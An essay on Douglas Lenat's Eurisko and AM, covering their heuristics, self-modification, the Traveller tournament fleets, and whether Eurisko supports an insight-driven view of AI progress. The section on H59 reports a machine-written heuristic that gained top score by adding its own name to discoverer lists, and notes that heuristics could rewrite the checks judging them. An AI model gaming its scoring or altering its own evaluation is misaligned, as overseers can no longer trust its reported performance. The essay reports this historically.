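# Eurisko and early self-modifying programs as evidence that AI would come from a key insight

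## What Eurisko was and why its meaning is disputed

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed the computer program Eurisko between 1976 and the early 1980s, mostly at Stanford University. The name is Greek for "I discover". Lenat gave the program the basic concepts of a field. Eurisko altered and combined them, tested the results, and kept those that scored well by standards Lenat had written. It worked much like AM, an earlier program of his, except that it could also alter its guiding rules, which were fixed in AM.

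Eurisko became famous through Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, a wargame in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on warships. In July 1981 Lenat, who had never played the game, entered a fleet designed by Eurisko in the American national tournament and won. He won again in 1982 with a quite different fleet, after the organisers had changed the rules. In his main paper on the program, *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat also reports work in seven other fields, including number theory and the design of three-dimensional microchips.

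People still argue about Eurisko because it seems to bear on how powerful AI will arrive. If one researcher with one good idea could write a program that improved its own rules and beat experienced players, then someone with a better idea might get much further, perhaps quite suddenly. Others have looked at the same program and concluded that something other than a lack of good ideas held it back.

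### Heuristics, search, Lisp and self-modification

A heuristic is a rule of thumb that suggests, rules out or judges steps without guaranteeing success. Someone who has lost their keys looks first in the coat they wore yesterday, which usually saves time but sometimes fails. The heuristics in Lenat's programs were more abstract. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984) paraphrases one of AM's heuristics as advice to try a more general version of a concept if it has few examples.

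Search means going through a set of possibilities to find one that meets some standard. Traveller fleets have too many possible designs to try them all. Lenat counts about fifty choices per ship with about ten options for each, which gives about 10^50 possible designs for a single ship, and a fleet may hold a hundred ships. Heuristics make such a search practicable by limiting it to a tiny fraction of the designs. The hit rate, the share of newly made concepts that turn out to be useful, measures how well they do this. In the microchip work, Lenat writes, about one in every 500 plausible candidates was an interesting device. The task would have been hopeless for a 1980s computer if the rate had been one in a billion, and a program would have been unnecessary if it had been one in five.

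Lenat wrote AM in the programming language Lisp and built Eurisko on the same language. Lisp programs are written as lists and can work on lists, so one program can take another apart, replace a piece and run the result. Lenat found that small edits to short Lisp definitions in mathematics often produced another meaningful mathematical idea, while the same edits to long, intricate heuristics nearly always produced rubbish.

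A program modifies itself when it changes the rules or code that determine what it does later. Computer scientists have dreamed of self-improving software since their field began, according to *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015). Eurisko rewrote heuristics and occasionally pieces of its own Lisp code, but Lenat admits that its edits to the code that controlled its main loop "always resulted in bugs".

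Recursive self-improvement is a stronger notion, in which each improvement makes the system better at finding the next. In *Recursion Magic* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, gives an example of how this can fizzle out. A program speeds up other programs but never has time to try every speedup it could find. Run on itself, it becomes 20 percent faster, which gives it time to find a few more speedups. If each further gain is one fifth of the one before, the total rises to 24 percent in the second round and 24.8 in the third, and levels off at 25. On this simple arithmetic, growth continues without limit only if each gain leads to another at least as large. Yudkowsky judges that Eurisko's changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes, and that the program "ran out of steam".

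### From AM to the recovered source code

Lenat's Stanford doctoral thesis, *AM* (July 1976), describes a program that began with 115 elementary notions from set theory and about 250 heuristics, and that reached natural numbers, multiplication and primes. Mathematicians had long known all of these, and Lenat says that AM discovered nothing new to mankind purely on its own. The share of its concepts that were good also fell as it moved away from sets. Johnson puts that share at 62.5 percent at first and less than 10 percent later, and reports that Lenat blamed the heuristics, which suited sets but were poor guides to arithmetic.

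AM had nevertheless raised large hopes. Ken Haase, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that it had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines "to our doorstep", and with amazingly simple methods. He added that no automated super-mathematicians followed. So people already associated Lenat's work with the idea that a simple trick might lead to very powerful AI before Eurisko had won anything.

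Lenat conceived Eurisko in the same year, 1976. According to the IT History Society, he had by then begun teaching at Carnegie Mellon University, and he returned to Stanford in 1978. He planned to let heuristics work on heuristics, as they had worked on mathematical concepts. For some years this went badly ("Time after time, the results were terrible"), until he changed the form in which he wrote the heuristics. The two tournament victories came in July 1981 and July 1982, and the main paper followed in 1983. Johnson's article of August 1984 told the story to general readers and included Lenat's recollection that the organisers would discontinue the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

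In 1984 Lenat left Stanford for the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, a research centre in Austin, Texas. There he founded Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer fact by fact, and worked on it for the rest of his life, as Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life* (2023) reports. Those who think Eurisko showed the need for knowledge cite this choice as evidence, since nobody knew the program better. But Cyc may have been less of a break from Eurisko than it looks. According to the encyclopedia entry on Eurisko at LessWrong, a discussion site where many writers on AI risk publish, Lenat started Cyc to supply Eurisko with general knowledge.

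Late that year, the engineer K. Eric Drexler drew a different lesson in *Space and Advanced Technology* (1984), an article for a magazine of space enthusiasts. He set Eurisko apart from other design software of the day because it learned from experience. He expected systems like it to grow, slowly at first and then faster, to a "turning point in ability" beyond which engineering would advance many times faster than before. But he cautioned that Eurisko's ability to find new ways of representing knowledge "remains sharply limited".

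Writers on AI risk later took an interest in Eurisko. Yudkowsky cited it in 1998 as an example of a big insight succeeding, and in 2008 he thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. LessWrong's entry describes it as one of the first recursively self-improving systems and as having "legendary status".

Eurisko became a legend partly because outsiders could not examine the program. Lenat had described its data structures and control loops at some length in 1983, but he had not released the code. The LessWrong post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* complained that a programmer could not tell from his introductory paper even what the main loop looked like. Lenat died on 31 August 2023. That November, a programmer who goes by White_Flame searched for some file names from the AM thesis and found Lenat's old directories in a public archive of Stanford files. The archive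 had kept them behind a password until his death. White_Flame's account, *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, adds that another enthusiast later got Eurisko running "with almost no changes".

### When one old program counts as evidence

On the insight-driven view, powerful AI will come mainly from a new design idea, possibly found by a few people, rather than from more computation and data. Yudkowsky argued for the importance of such ideas in *Re: Singularity*, a September 1998 message to the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson had objected that if half a dozen big insights explained most progress in AI, they would fit on one page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good at AI as the experts, which is plainly not the case. Yudkowsky answered that the core of general relativity fits into two sentences and still takes years to understand. He also put Eurisko's core idea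 in one sentence: heuristics that apply to any field can apply to heuristics themselves, and so improve themselves. Lenat, he wrote, "produced a big win using a big insight". Hanson pointed out that Lenat himself had come away believing that progress now depended on collecting a great many small pieces of knowledge.

The word "insight" means different things in this 1998 exchange and the 2008 post. In the exchange, it means an idea that Lenat had as Eurisko's designer. In the post, it means the abstract knowledge that lets people search without trying everything, which Eurisko lacked. The two meanings are compatible, since a designer might one day have the insight that gives a program insight, but they are supported by different evidence. Eurisko's victories are supposed to show what Lenat's idea could do, while its stalling is supposed to show what the program was missing.

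Eurisko supports the insight-driven view only if it did something hard, succeeded because of its design, and ran into limits that better design can remove.

Eurisko won a national tournament against practised players, and it could not have done so by trying every fleet. But a task that is hard for people may not demand much of a program. Lenat says Eurisko found loopholes in the rulebook, interactions among rules that the game's designers had not foreseen, in a space that few people had explored. Its success may owe as much to that lack of exploration as to the program's ability to search. Lenat thought the victory was still real, since he had set out to win a tournament and not to advance naval science. But how little the game had been explored matters a good deal to anyone who wants to infer something about engineering or research from the win.

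The causal condition, that the win came from the idea of heuristics that improve heuristics, is harder to check because several other things could also explain the win. Lenat entered 146 concepts for the game by hand, and the program ran for 1,300 hours of processor time. Lenat also went through the results each morning, throwing out heuristics he thought mistaken and rewarding those he liked, which is why he divided the credit for the win "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko". Repeating the runs with each of these factors removed in turn would help show how much each contributed, but Lenat describes no such comparison for the fleets.

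Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, made a similar complaint about AM. He said it behaved successfully but was a "methodological failure", because nobody had done the follow-up studies that would explain why it worked and why it stopped working. This is a little harsh on Lenat. His thesis reports experiments in which he changed AM's concepts and heuristics and observed the effects, and Haase thought his later efforts to explain AM's problems were novel in a field that seldom revisited its projects. The complaint applies more strongly to Eurisko, because people outside Lenat's circle had no code to experiment on for four decades.

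The record before 1983 gives the insight-driven view some support. When Lenat first applied heuristics to each other, they produced junk. He then broke each heuristic into many small labelled parts, which shrank the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3, and the program began to produce useful heuristics. A design idea removed that obstacle, but it does not follow that one would have removed the next. If Eurisko stalled because it had too little knowledge about the world, the remedy may be decades of data entry. If it stalled because it could try too few possibilities, or had no learned way to tell which changes were promising, the remedy is hardware and training data. In either case, a better-designed Eurisko on the same machine would also have stalled, though perhaps later.

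Even a program that met all three conditions would be a single case. It could show that a design idea can matter a great deal, but the insight-driven view is that such ideas will matter most. To judge that claim, one would also have to count the largely forgotten programs that were based on equally clever ideas and failed.

There are four main readings of what Eurisko showed. The first is that design is powerful, since a good idea about self-improvement achieved a lot on the computers of 1981 and a better one would achieve more. The second is that knowledge is necessary, because a program that starts from a few hundred concepts and rules soon uses up what they can yield. The third is that Eurisko lacked computing power and learned models, meaning systems that have learned from large amounts of data which changes are worth trying. The fourth and most sceptical is that Eurisko showed less than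 its admirers claimed, because Lenat did much of the work himself.

Sceptics dispute what caused Eurisko's tournament wins. People who stress knowledge or computation can accept that the program's design won the tournaments and still deny that better design alone would have kept it improving. More than one of these readings could be right, since Lenat may have done much of the selecting and the program may also have run short of knowledge.

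## How AM and Eurisko worked

AM stored each mathematical concept as a record with about two dozen named fields, such as its definition, known examples and more general versions. Lenat called these fields facets in his thesis and slots later. He supplied little besides the definitions for the 115 starting concepts. From then on, all AM did was choose a slot of some concept and try to fill it in. Filling slots produced new concepts, each with blank slots of its own, so the number of tasks kept growing.

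### Short definitions that small edits could change

AM defined concepts with Lisp predicates, which are functions that return true or false. A definition of "prime number", for example, would return true for 7 and false for 8. AM could run this code to look for examples. It could also copy the code and alter it to define a new concept.

Lenat illustrates this with the concept SetOfSets. In slightly simplified Lisp, its definition reads:

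`(AND (Set s) (EVERY s Set))`

The first part checks that s is a set, and the second that every element of s is a set too. To generalise the concept, AM could write List wherever the code had Set:

`(AND (List s) (EVERY s List))`

In this code a set is a list with no repeated elements, so anything that passes the old test also passes the new one. The list ((1 2) (1 2)) passes only the new test, because its two elements are the same. AM assumed, without proving it, that the new code defined something similar to SetOfSets but more general. It made a record for the new concept and might look for examples later. In Lenat's view, AM was exploring the space of "small Lisp predicates", and it was something of a fluke that so many of them were sensible mathematics.

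Another kind of edit removed part of a definition. Two lists are equal if their first elements are equal and the remainders are equal, so the code for equality calls itself twice, once for each comparison. *The Nature of Heuristics* (Lenat, 1982) describes a heuristic that deleted one of the two calls. Deleting the call that compares the remainders left a test for whether two lists have the same first element. Deleting the call that compares the first elements left a procedure that repeatedly removes an element from each list and returns true if both run out together, which tests whether the lists have the same length. This second test led AM to numbers.

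### How AM chose what to do

AM used heuristics both to choose these edits and to make them. Lenat wrote all the heuristics by hand, 243 of them by his later count. Each had a condition (the IF part) and some actions (the THEN part). An action could only put an entry in a slot, create a concept, or propose a task for later. Lenat attached each heuristic to the most general concept it applied to. When AM worked on a concept, it collected only the heuristics attached to that concept or to any more general concept above it.

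Proposed tasks went on an agenda, together with the reasons for doing them. One sample entry in Lenat's thesis is the task of finding examples of sets. It has three reasons: AM knew no examples yet (rated 100), the lack of examples had made another task fail (100), and AM had recently worked on a related concept (200). A formula turned the ratings into a priority:

priority = √(R₁² + R₂² + …) × (0.2A + 0.3F + 0.5C)

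The Rs are the ratings of the reasons, scaled to a common range, and A, F and C are the worth of the action type, slot and concept. Before scaling, the square root for the three reasons above is about 245, which is more than the highest rating alone but well below the sum of 400. A few weak reasons could therefore raise a task's priority without outweighing a strong one. AM always took the task with the highest priority, and a task's priority also determined how much time and memory it could use.

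Lenat's experiments suggest that the formula for ranking tasks mattered more for how clever AM seemed than for what it could find. The formula's exact form made little difference. When Lenat had AM alternate between its best task and one picked at random, it still ran at about half its usual speed, but it no longer looked like a rational researcher to the person watching.

In one run, following a heuristic to look at extreme cases, AM examined numbers with very few divisors. It found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with two and 11 with three. It then picked 49 from the last group and found that 49 was also an odd number and a perfect square. Of those two concepts, only "perfect square" also fitted the other ten numbers. AM next took the square roots of all 11 numbers, and every root had exactly two divisors. It raised its interest score for numbers with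 two divisors from 100 to 600, and the user told it to call them primes.

### Why the same edits ruined heuristics

AM's heuristics suited sets, and AM could not write better ones for the new subjects it reached. *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search* (Lenat, 1983) describes the process Lenat wanted instead. A researcher gathers data, looks for patterns, forms hypotheses and makes new definitions, all of which AM could already do. The researcher also occasionally turns experience into new heuristics and, more rarely, changes the vocabulary in which the knowledge is written. Lenat intended Eurisko to do these last two things as well, with heuristics guiding them like everything else.

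Lenat's first attempt, letting AM's heuristics edit one another, failed because of how he had written them. The IF part of a heuristic could contain almost any Lisp test that ran in under a tenth of a second and changed nothing. Lenat had already conceded in his thesis that this freedom made it hard for AM to inspect its own heuristics or write new ones, a need he had not foreseen. Many of the IF and THEN parts were more than a page long.

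In a two-line predicate like the one for SetOfSets, nearly every symbol stands for a mathematical idea, so replacing one usually produces another mathematical idea. A page of code also contains loops, printing commands and checks that keep later steps from crashing, and a replacement there is likely to break something. A milder form of this problem had already appeared in AM's mathematical work, where the share of useful results fell as its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page.

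Length was part of the problem, but an edit can also fail when nothing in the code records what a piece is for. Lenat gives the example of an expert system for chemical spills, with separate rules recommending lime for sulphuric, acetic and hydrochloric acid. If the lime runs out and a program replaces "lime" with "lye", the rules for acetic and hydrochloric acid still work, because lime was there only to neutralise the acid. The sulphuric acid rule fails because lime also turns that acid into a solid that settles out, whereas the compound that lye forms stays dissolved. The three rules look alike, so the program would need a note of why each one recommends lime to know where the substitution is safe.

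Even the word AND had two uses in Lisp. It could join two independent conditions, or it could mean that the second made sense only if the first was true, as when a program checks that a square exists on a grid before reading what is in it. Dropping a condition gives a more general test in the first case but may cause an error in the second. One such error, in Eurisko's work on circuits, happened to produce a very small design for a memory cell, but these errors usually produced nothing useful.

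### Splitting IF and THEN into slots

Lenat's remedy was to look through the heuristics for code that did the same sort of job and give each job its own slot. For instance, many heuristics printed a message near the end of their run. He created a slot called ThenFinallyPrint, moved the printing commands into it, and deleted them from the THEN parts. The commands also became shorter, because the slot's definition could hold whatever they had in common. He repeated this for other kinds of test and action until no general IF or THEN slot remained.

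Lenat shows the operation of composing two functions, F and G, written in this style. Composing them means feeding the result of G into F. One slot holds a quick check that F and G are functions. Another holds a check that F can accept some of G's results, and a third requires at least two seconds of processor time. The actions have separate slots for proposing tasks, making conjectures, printing and creating new concepts.

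The average piece of code was now about 3 lines long, and each piece had a known purpose. Lenat explains that an entry in the slot ThenDefineNewConcepts would be a series of commands that create units, would probably copy and modify an existing unit, and should take about ten seconds per new unit. With this much information about a piece of code, a program can choose a sensible edit and detect when something has gone wrong.

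This idea got Eurisko going, and its origin bears on whether the program is evidence for the power of insight. Lenat and his colleagues found the new slots gradually, over several years of tinkering, and Eurisko took over part of the job only later. By Lenat's account, the computer scientist Saul Amarel had predicted both the problem and its solution "remarkably well" many years earlier. So the insight was available in print, but Lenat still needed years of work with a real program to see that it applied.

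The number of heuristics also fell. Lenat, Herbert Simon and Woody Bledsoe reviewed AM's 243 heuristics and found that most were special cases that did no better than the general rule above them, and that fewer than fifty could do the same work.

### Units and Worth

Eurisko's records were called units. The slots below are some of those in EnergyGun, a unit for one of the weapons in the Traveller game.

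| Slot | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| IsA | DefensiveWeaponType, OffensiveWeaponType, PhysGameObj | the most specific classes it belongs to |
| Worth | 100 (originally 500) | how useful energy guns are on a ship |
| MyWorth | 400 (originally 500) | how useful this unit has been to Eurisko |
| Rarity | 0.11, 1, 9 | one of the nine weapons examined in a recent run was an energy gun |
| MyCreator | DLenat | who or what made the unit |
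| MyTimeOfCreation | 4 June 1981, 16:19:46 | when |

The prefix "My" marks facts about the unit as a piece of data rather than about the gun. Worth fell because dozens of simulated battles showed that a fleet could buy enough armour to make energy guns harmless, so ships that carried them lost. MyWorth fell because Eurisko had spent time looking for analogies between this gun and other weapons and had found little.

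Slots had units as well. The unit for IsA listed Examples as its inverse, so when Eurisko added EnergyGun to a class, it also added EnergyGun to that class's list of examples. Because the unit for a slot specified what could go in it, Eurisko could introduce a new kind of slot in much the same way as a new kind of number or ship.

A heuristic was also a unit, with slots for its conditions, actions, Worth, origin and average running time. The same operation that changed a slot of EnergyGun could therefore change a slot of a heuristic.

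### Topics, tasks and heuristics

Eurisko ran in three nested loops. The outer loop chose a topic such as number theory or games, the middle loop chose a task within that topic, and the inner loop chose a heuristic to apply to the task. Each loop selected something, carried it out, and then held a post-mortem.

AM had a single agenda, whereas Eurisko started with eight topics and kept a separate agenda for each. Lenat had noticed that research on a subject tends to slow down and then pick up after a lucky find, so a program that left each subject at the first lull would make only superficial discoveries. Eurisko therefore stayed with a topic for minutes at least, and in rare cases for days of processor time. To find the right agenda for a new task, it started from the task's concept and moved up through more general concepts until it reached a topic. A task about palindromic numbers would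 go on two agendas, number theory and aesthetics. Heuristics could also split an agenda that had grown to more than four times the average length. In one run, the games agenda was split into one for Traveller and one for all other games. The two merged days later, when Eurisko was running out of things to try in Traveller.

The reasons for doing a task could go stale while it waited in the queue, leaving its rating out of date. Re-rating every task would have been slow, so Lenat had Eurisko re-rate tasks one at a time, starting with the highest rated. This worked because ratings almost never rose during the wait. Suppose the top task is rated 800 and the second 700. Eurisko re-rates the first, and if it has dropped to 600, puts it back in the queue and re-rates the second. If the second comes out at 690 and no other task is rated higher, Eurisko can start on it at once, since the other ratings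 are unlikely to have risen.

To carry out a task, Eurisko first searched for heuristics that might help. It then chose or put together a procedure for running them, which determined the order in which it tried their slots. If time was short, it tried the conditions about time first, and if the user was typing impatiently, it tried the printing actions first. In the post-mortem, it recorded how long the task had taken and how many heuristics had succeeded. If the task failed, Eurisko usually put it back on the agenda along with new tasks that might make it possible. If those succeeded, the original task's priority rose.

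Running a single heuristic was supposed to take about a minute. The program first ran the quick test in the heuristic's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot. It went on to the slower, more exact test in IfTrulyRelevant, and then to the actions, only if the first test came out true. Afterwards it recorded the time and memory used and any new units created. Other heuristics could draw conclusions from these records, so the program could learn from its own behaviour.

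### Heuristics that changed heuristics

Lenat's clearest example of one heuristic producing another uses a very general rule, only a few lines long, that he labels R22. It looks for two slots that can hold the same type of thing and writes a new heuristic that recommends considering the case where their contents are equal. For a function with two inputs, the new heuristic is to see what happens when both inputs are the same. This gives doubling when applied to addition and squaring when applied to multiplication. If R22 instead pairs a function's input with its output, the new heuristic is to look for values that the function leaves unchanged. Both heuristics are standard in mathematics.

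A heuristic could even work on itself. One called R26 rewrote a concept when a usually dull slot held something more interesting than a usually important one. R26 used a lot of processor time, so its condition about having enough time, usually a minor one, mattered more than usual. Applied to itself, R26 produced a version that checked for spare time as part of its first test. The new version did better, the original's Worth fell, and Eurisko eventually archived the original. The gain was modest, since the new rule gave the same advice, only less often.

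Lenat had expected to treat rules about rules like any other rules. Eurisko later defined them as a separate class, mainly for what he calls aesthetic reasons. It kept the distinction because it detected that these rules usually took much longer to run on other rules than on ordinary concepts. For example, the program can judge a new kind of ship by simulating some battles, but to judge a new rule about ships, it may first have to design and test a dozen of them.

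Lenat's most detailed example concerns a heuristic called H12. He does not explain what the heuristic was, only that it had worked many times. Another heuristic was that an operation with many successes is worth generalising. This applied to H12 because a heuristic is a kind of operation. The task "Generalise H12" went on an agenda and eventually reached the top.

Several heuristics then proposed ways to do it. One replaced the AND joining the conditions in H12's IfPotentiallyRelevant slot with OR, so the new version, H12′, needed only one of them to hold. H12′ passed this first test much more often, but the IfTrulyRelevant slot was unchanged and rejected all the extra cases. The looser test wasn't noticeably faster to run either. Since the edit had gained nothing, Eurisko deleted H12′.

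The program then wrote several new heuristics, any one of which would have prevented H12′ from surviving. One forbade replacing AND with OR in an IF slot of a heuristic. Another forbade generalising an IfPotentiallyRelevant slot, and a third forbade changing the main connective in any slot. Because all of these rules were based on a single failure, most were bound to be too sweeping, so Eurisko followed each of them only some of the time and kept detailed records of the results. The first rule and a variant of the second eventually became permanent.

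This is self-modification in a fairly strong sense, because the program changed the rules that governed its later changes to rules. It also comes close to what people mean by recursive self-improvement. However, Eurisko had learned only to avoid one unprofitable edit. This saved time on every later attempt to generalise a heuristic, but it did not suggest what to try instead. Lenat gives no figure for the time saved.

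### Adding to its own vocabulary

Eurisko could also add new kinds of slot. In the work on microchips, each device had a slot called Parts. Devices had only a handful of parts at first, but some soon had dozens or even hundreds. One heuristic looked for slots with more than three times the average number of entries and proposed dividing them. Another suggested ways to divide them, such as grouping entries written in the same format. Gates, doped regions, channels and wires each had a recognisable format, so the program replaced Parts with slots called Gates, DopedRegions and so on.

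This change let Eurisko write a heuristic about gates alone in a line or two, without code to pick the gates out of a long list. Lenat had gained the same advantage when he split up IF and THEN by hand. He thought the ability to add new kinds of slot was one of the program's most important for the long run, although Eurisko used it rarely, adding on average one kind of slot for every seven heuristics it found.

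### H59 and the protected code

One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999, almost the highest possible score. Lenat and his colleagues were excited and examined it, but could not see what made it so good. After watching it closely, they found that whenever another heuristic produced a conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

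Eurisko judged heuristics partly by what they had helped to discover, but it did not check the names listed as discoverers. H59 therefore received credit for every success without contributing to any. Lenat does not say which edit produced H59, but once it existed, the scoring system rewarded it. This is a failure of credit assignment, which means working out which parts of a system deserve credit for a result.

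Lenat found it hard to stop heuristics from altering the list of discoverers, because they had full access to Eurisko's code and could also alter any check he put on the list. He settled on a small "meta-level" of protected code that the rest of the system could not modify. This was a retreat from the original plan, but without it Eurisko could also rewrite the standard by which it judged its own changes.

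Another odd heuristic needed no such measures. During an experiment that Lenat calls ill-advised, Eurisko wrote a rule that all machine-written heuristics were terrible and should be deleted. Because the rule was itself machine-written, it was among the first that Eurisko deleted.

With the protected code in place, Eurisko could still create, edit and delete the units for its subject matter and its heuristics. It could also change their scores, add kinds of slot, divide or merge agendas, and assemble new procedures for running heuristics. Units also described about half of Eurisko's own functions and 200 common functions of Interlisp, the version of Lisp it ran on. All of its successful edits to programs were to functions described in this way. Eurisko could access much of its other code but had no description to guide an edit, and a blind change to a large program nearly always causes an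 error.

The main control loop was also a unit, so that Eurisko could try to improve it, but every attempt ended in bugs. Lenat describes only the protected code as off limits to the program, and he does not list what that code contained. Even the user had no built-in authority. A request from the keyboard went on the agenda as a very high-priority task, but another task could still come first. Eurisko responded quickly to interruptions only because it had rules about courtesy.

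## The Traveller victories and Eurisko's other results

Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, or TCS, is more about designing warships than commanding them. More than a hundred pages of rules set out what each component costs and how it affects the rest of the ship. For example, thicker armour makes a ship less manoeuvrable, and a stronger engine may need more fuel. A player designs each type of ship and then decides how many of each to build with a budget of a trillion credits.

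Once two fleets meet in Traveller, each side has little to decide beyond which ships to put in the front line, which to hold in reserve and what to fire at. In *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* (Munn, Clark and colleagues), a 1995 discussion among Traveller enthusiasts, one player called this lack of manoeuvre a major weakness of the combat rules. For Lenat it was part of the game's appeal. Since most battles were tactically trivial, Eurisko could win by designing a good fleet, even if it was bad at tactics.

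### Designing fleets by simulated battle

Most of the 146 units that Lenat typed in described weapons, parts of ships or types of damage, and together they contained the rules of the game. The unit for energy guns dates from 4 June 1981, so he was still adding units a month before the tournament. He also added three heuristics for managing a simulated battle, which could end it early based on the relative strength of the two sides. If one side was ahead and its lead kept growing, it was counted as the winner, and if little changed for several rounds, the battle was a draw.

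Lenat started Eurisko with a conventional fleet of twenty large, fairly fast ships, each with moderate armour, some small weapons and one huge gun. There was good reason to think this design was close to the best possible. The game's designers had analysed the game with linear programming, a mathematical method for finding the best mix of purchases under a set of limits, and concluded that a player should buy about twenty giant ships. Most tournament entrants did roughly that.

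Eurisko altered the number of ships, their size or their weapons, discarded any fleet that broke the game's rules, and had the others fight. After each battle it compared the two fleets and wrote several design rules, each of which would have favoured the winner. It checked these against its records of earlier battles. If more than one rule fit those records, it designed new fleets that each followed one rule and broke the others, and had those fight. Sometimes fleet A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Eurisko then kept all the rules involved but lowered their Worth, and tried a very different design.

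The first alterations were random, but patterns soon appeared. Fleets did better with more ships, smaller ships and heavier armour. Eurisko turned these patterns into heuristics, which then narrowed the range of alterations it tried.

Eurisko did not always learn the right lesson from a defeat. Ships with energy guns kept losing because armour stopped the guns, but Eurisko derived the heuristic that a weapon with no long-range fire is probably not worth buying in large numbers. Lenat thought the rule was a good one anyway.

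Each simulated battle took between 2 and 30 minutes. Johnson's count of about 10,000 battles is consistent with Lenat's total of 1,300 hours of processor time, which works out to just under 8 minutes a battle.

The period the two figures cover is less clear. Johnson places all 10,000 battles before the first victory, but Lenat finished revising his paper in October 1982, after the second. He had given only about 500 hours in *The Nature of Heuristics*, also from 1982. If Eurisko fought 10,000 battles in 500 hours, each took 3 minutes on average, so nearly all must have been close to the minimum length. The two larger figures more likely cover the work for both tournaments.

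A far higher estimate reached more readers through Malcolm Gladwell's *New Yorker* article about underdogs, which the blog Bayou Renaissance Man (2009) quotes at length. In his version, Eurisko ran on a hundred computers for ten hours a night for about a month. That comes to 30,000 hours, more than twenty times what Lenat reported in 1983. Lenat's paper mentions "one or more" machines running overnight, and Johnson mentions one personal computer in Lenat's office. By the earlier accounts, both fleets together took the equivalent of about 54 days on a single early-1980s workstation.

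### The fleet of 1981

The game's magazine, the *Journal of the Travellers' Aid Society*, published a class-by-class list of the winning fleet. Munn and colleagues reproduced it, as did Hobby Pages' *Note to Self* (2025), a hobbyist's attempt to separate fact from folklore.

| Class | Ships | Tons each | Agility | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurisko | 75 | 11,100 | 2 | main battle line, with many small missile weapons |
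| Garter | 4 | 12,000 | 4 | fleet tender |
| Cisor | 4 | 19,980 | 0 | carries a large meson gun |
| Queller | 3 | 19,600 | 0 | destroys very agile small ships, with a large particle accelerator |
| Wasp | 7 | 1,000 | 6 | "lifeboat" that is very hard to hit |
| Bee | 3 | 99 | 0 | small fighter |

Eurisko-class ships were hollowed-out asteroids, a cheap kind of hull, with very heavy armour and slow engines. Each cost about 13 billion credits, whereas a player who spent the whole budget on twenty ships paid an average of 50 billion per ship. A giant gun could destroy a Eurisko-class ship with one shot, but that shot destroyed only a fairly cheap ship.

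In a typical battle, as Lenat describes it, the enemy sank about 15 of Eurisko's 96 ships in the first exchange of fire and lost about 5 of its own 20. After the second exchange, Eurisko had 70 ships and the enemy had 11. After two more, Eurisko had 46 and the enemy had 1, and a fifth exchange finished the battle. Eurisko lost more ships than its opponent every time, but a smaller share of its fleet.

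Lenat calls this the most common course of a battle, but few battles can have lasted that long. By his own account, the second opponent did some calculations and resigned without firing, and the later ones resigned during the first or second round of combat. Most of Eurisko's matches ended within minutes, while other matches took two to four hours.

Many of the fleet's weapons were too weak to do much damage. Kenneth Hagler, one of the players in the 1995 discussion, could not see how such clumsy, weakly armed ships had won. Another player, Hans Rancke-Madsen, suspected that the extra guns served as armour, because the rules let the defender choose which weapon a hit would remove. Lenat's paper supports this explanation, since it says that most of the ships carried a single laser among their fifty or so groups of weapons, and that the laser's only use was to absorb damage.

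Eurisko also used the casualty rules, under which a hit on the crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Lenat writes that Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 aboard. The first such hit killed one person and left enough to run the ship. No ship in the published list has a crew of 101, so this example may come from another design. The Eurisko class had a crew of 131. If that figure includes the 35 marines listed separately, 96 people ran the ship, and a hit that left 100 would still have left enough.

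Eurisko discovered the lifeboat, a tiny and very agile ship, by accident. In one simulated battle, a poor fleet included one, and the nearly victorious enemy failed to hit it round after round. Eurisko adopted the rule that a fleet should include such a ship, then looked for something that could destroy one in case an opponent had the same idea. It found a slow ship with the best possible computer and one enormous accelerator, a weapon that did little damage to armoured ships but was easy to aim.

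The published list doesn't quite fit Lenat's description of the lifeboat as purely defensive, or Johnson's statement that it was unarmed. According to Hobby Pages' key to the ship codes, the Wasp had the same armour as the Eurisko class and carried a group of missiles. The list also has seven Wasps, whereas Lenat mentions only one ship of this kind. He may have been remembering the ship in the simulation, which was unarmoured.

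These special ships mattered only in the final, where the opponent also had heavily armoured, slow ships with few large weapons. Lenat told the opponent that if Eurisko's fleet began to lose, it could leave a lifeboat in front, withdraw everything else for repairs, and start the battle again. It could repeat this until it was winning. The opponent had nothing that could hit the lifeboat, and after a few calculations he surrendered.

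A human player reached the final with a less extreme version of Eurisko's design. In the view of Hobby Pages, this runner-up would also have beaten all the conventional fleets. The main idea of Eurisko's fleet, many armoured ships with small weapons, therefore looks less like something only Eurisko could have found. Eurisko's fleet was ahead of the runner-up's mainly in its special ships.

In *Theory Formation by Heuristic Search*, Lenat credits another trick to the general heuristic of using the same thing for both inputs, which turns multiplication into squaring. The rules required each fleet to keep some ships back as fuel tenders, and Lenat writes that the heuristic led "us" to consider using warships as the tenders. Damaged ships at the front could then swap places with fresh ones at the rear. The rules had always permitted this, but players had used it only in desperation.

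The most general lesson Eurisko learned from the game was that the best choice is nearly always near, but not at, an extreme. The main ships had an agility of 2, just above the minimum, and one of each kind of small weapon instead of none or many. The fleet had 96 ships, when the limit was 100.

Lenat writes that the victory made Eurisko the top-ranked player in the United States, but according to Hobby Pages, there were three such competitions in 1981. Lenat won the one at the Origins convention in California. The other two were in New Jersey and Wisconsin, and the three winners never played each other.

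### New rules and a different fleet

The organisers disliked what had happened and rewrote the rules for 1982. They banned repairs during battle, which made the unhittable ship almost worthless, and made it slower for ships to swap places between front and rear.

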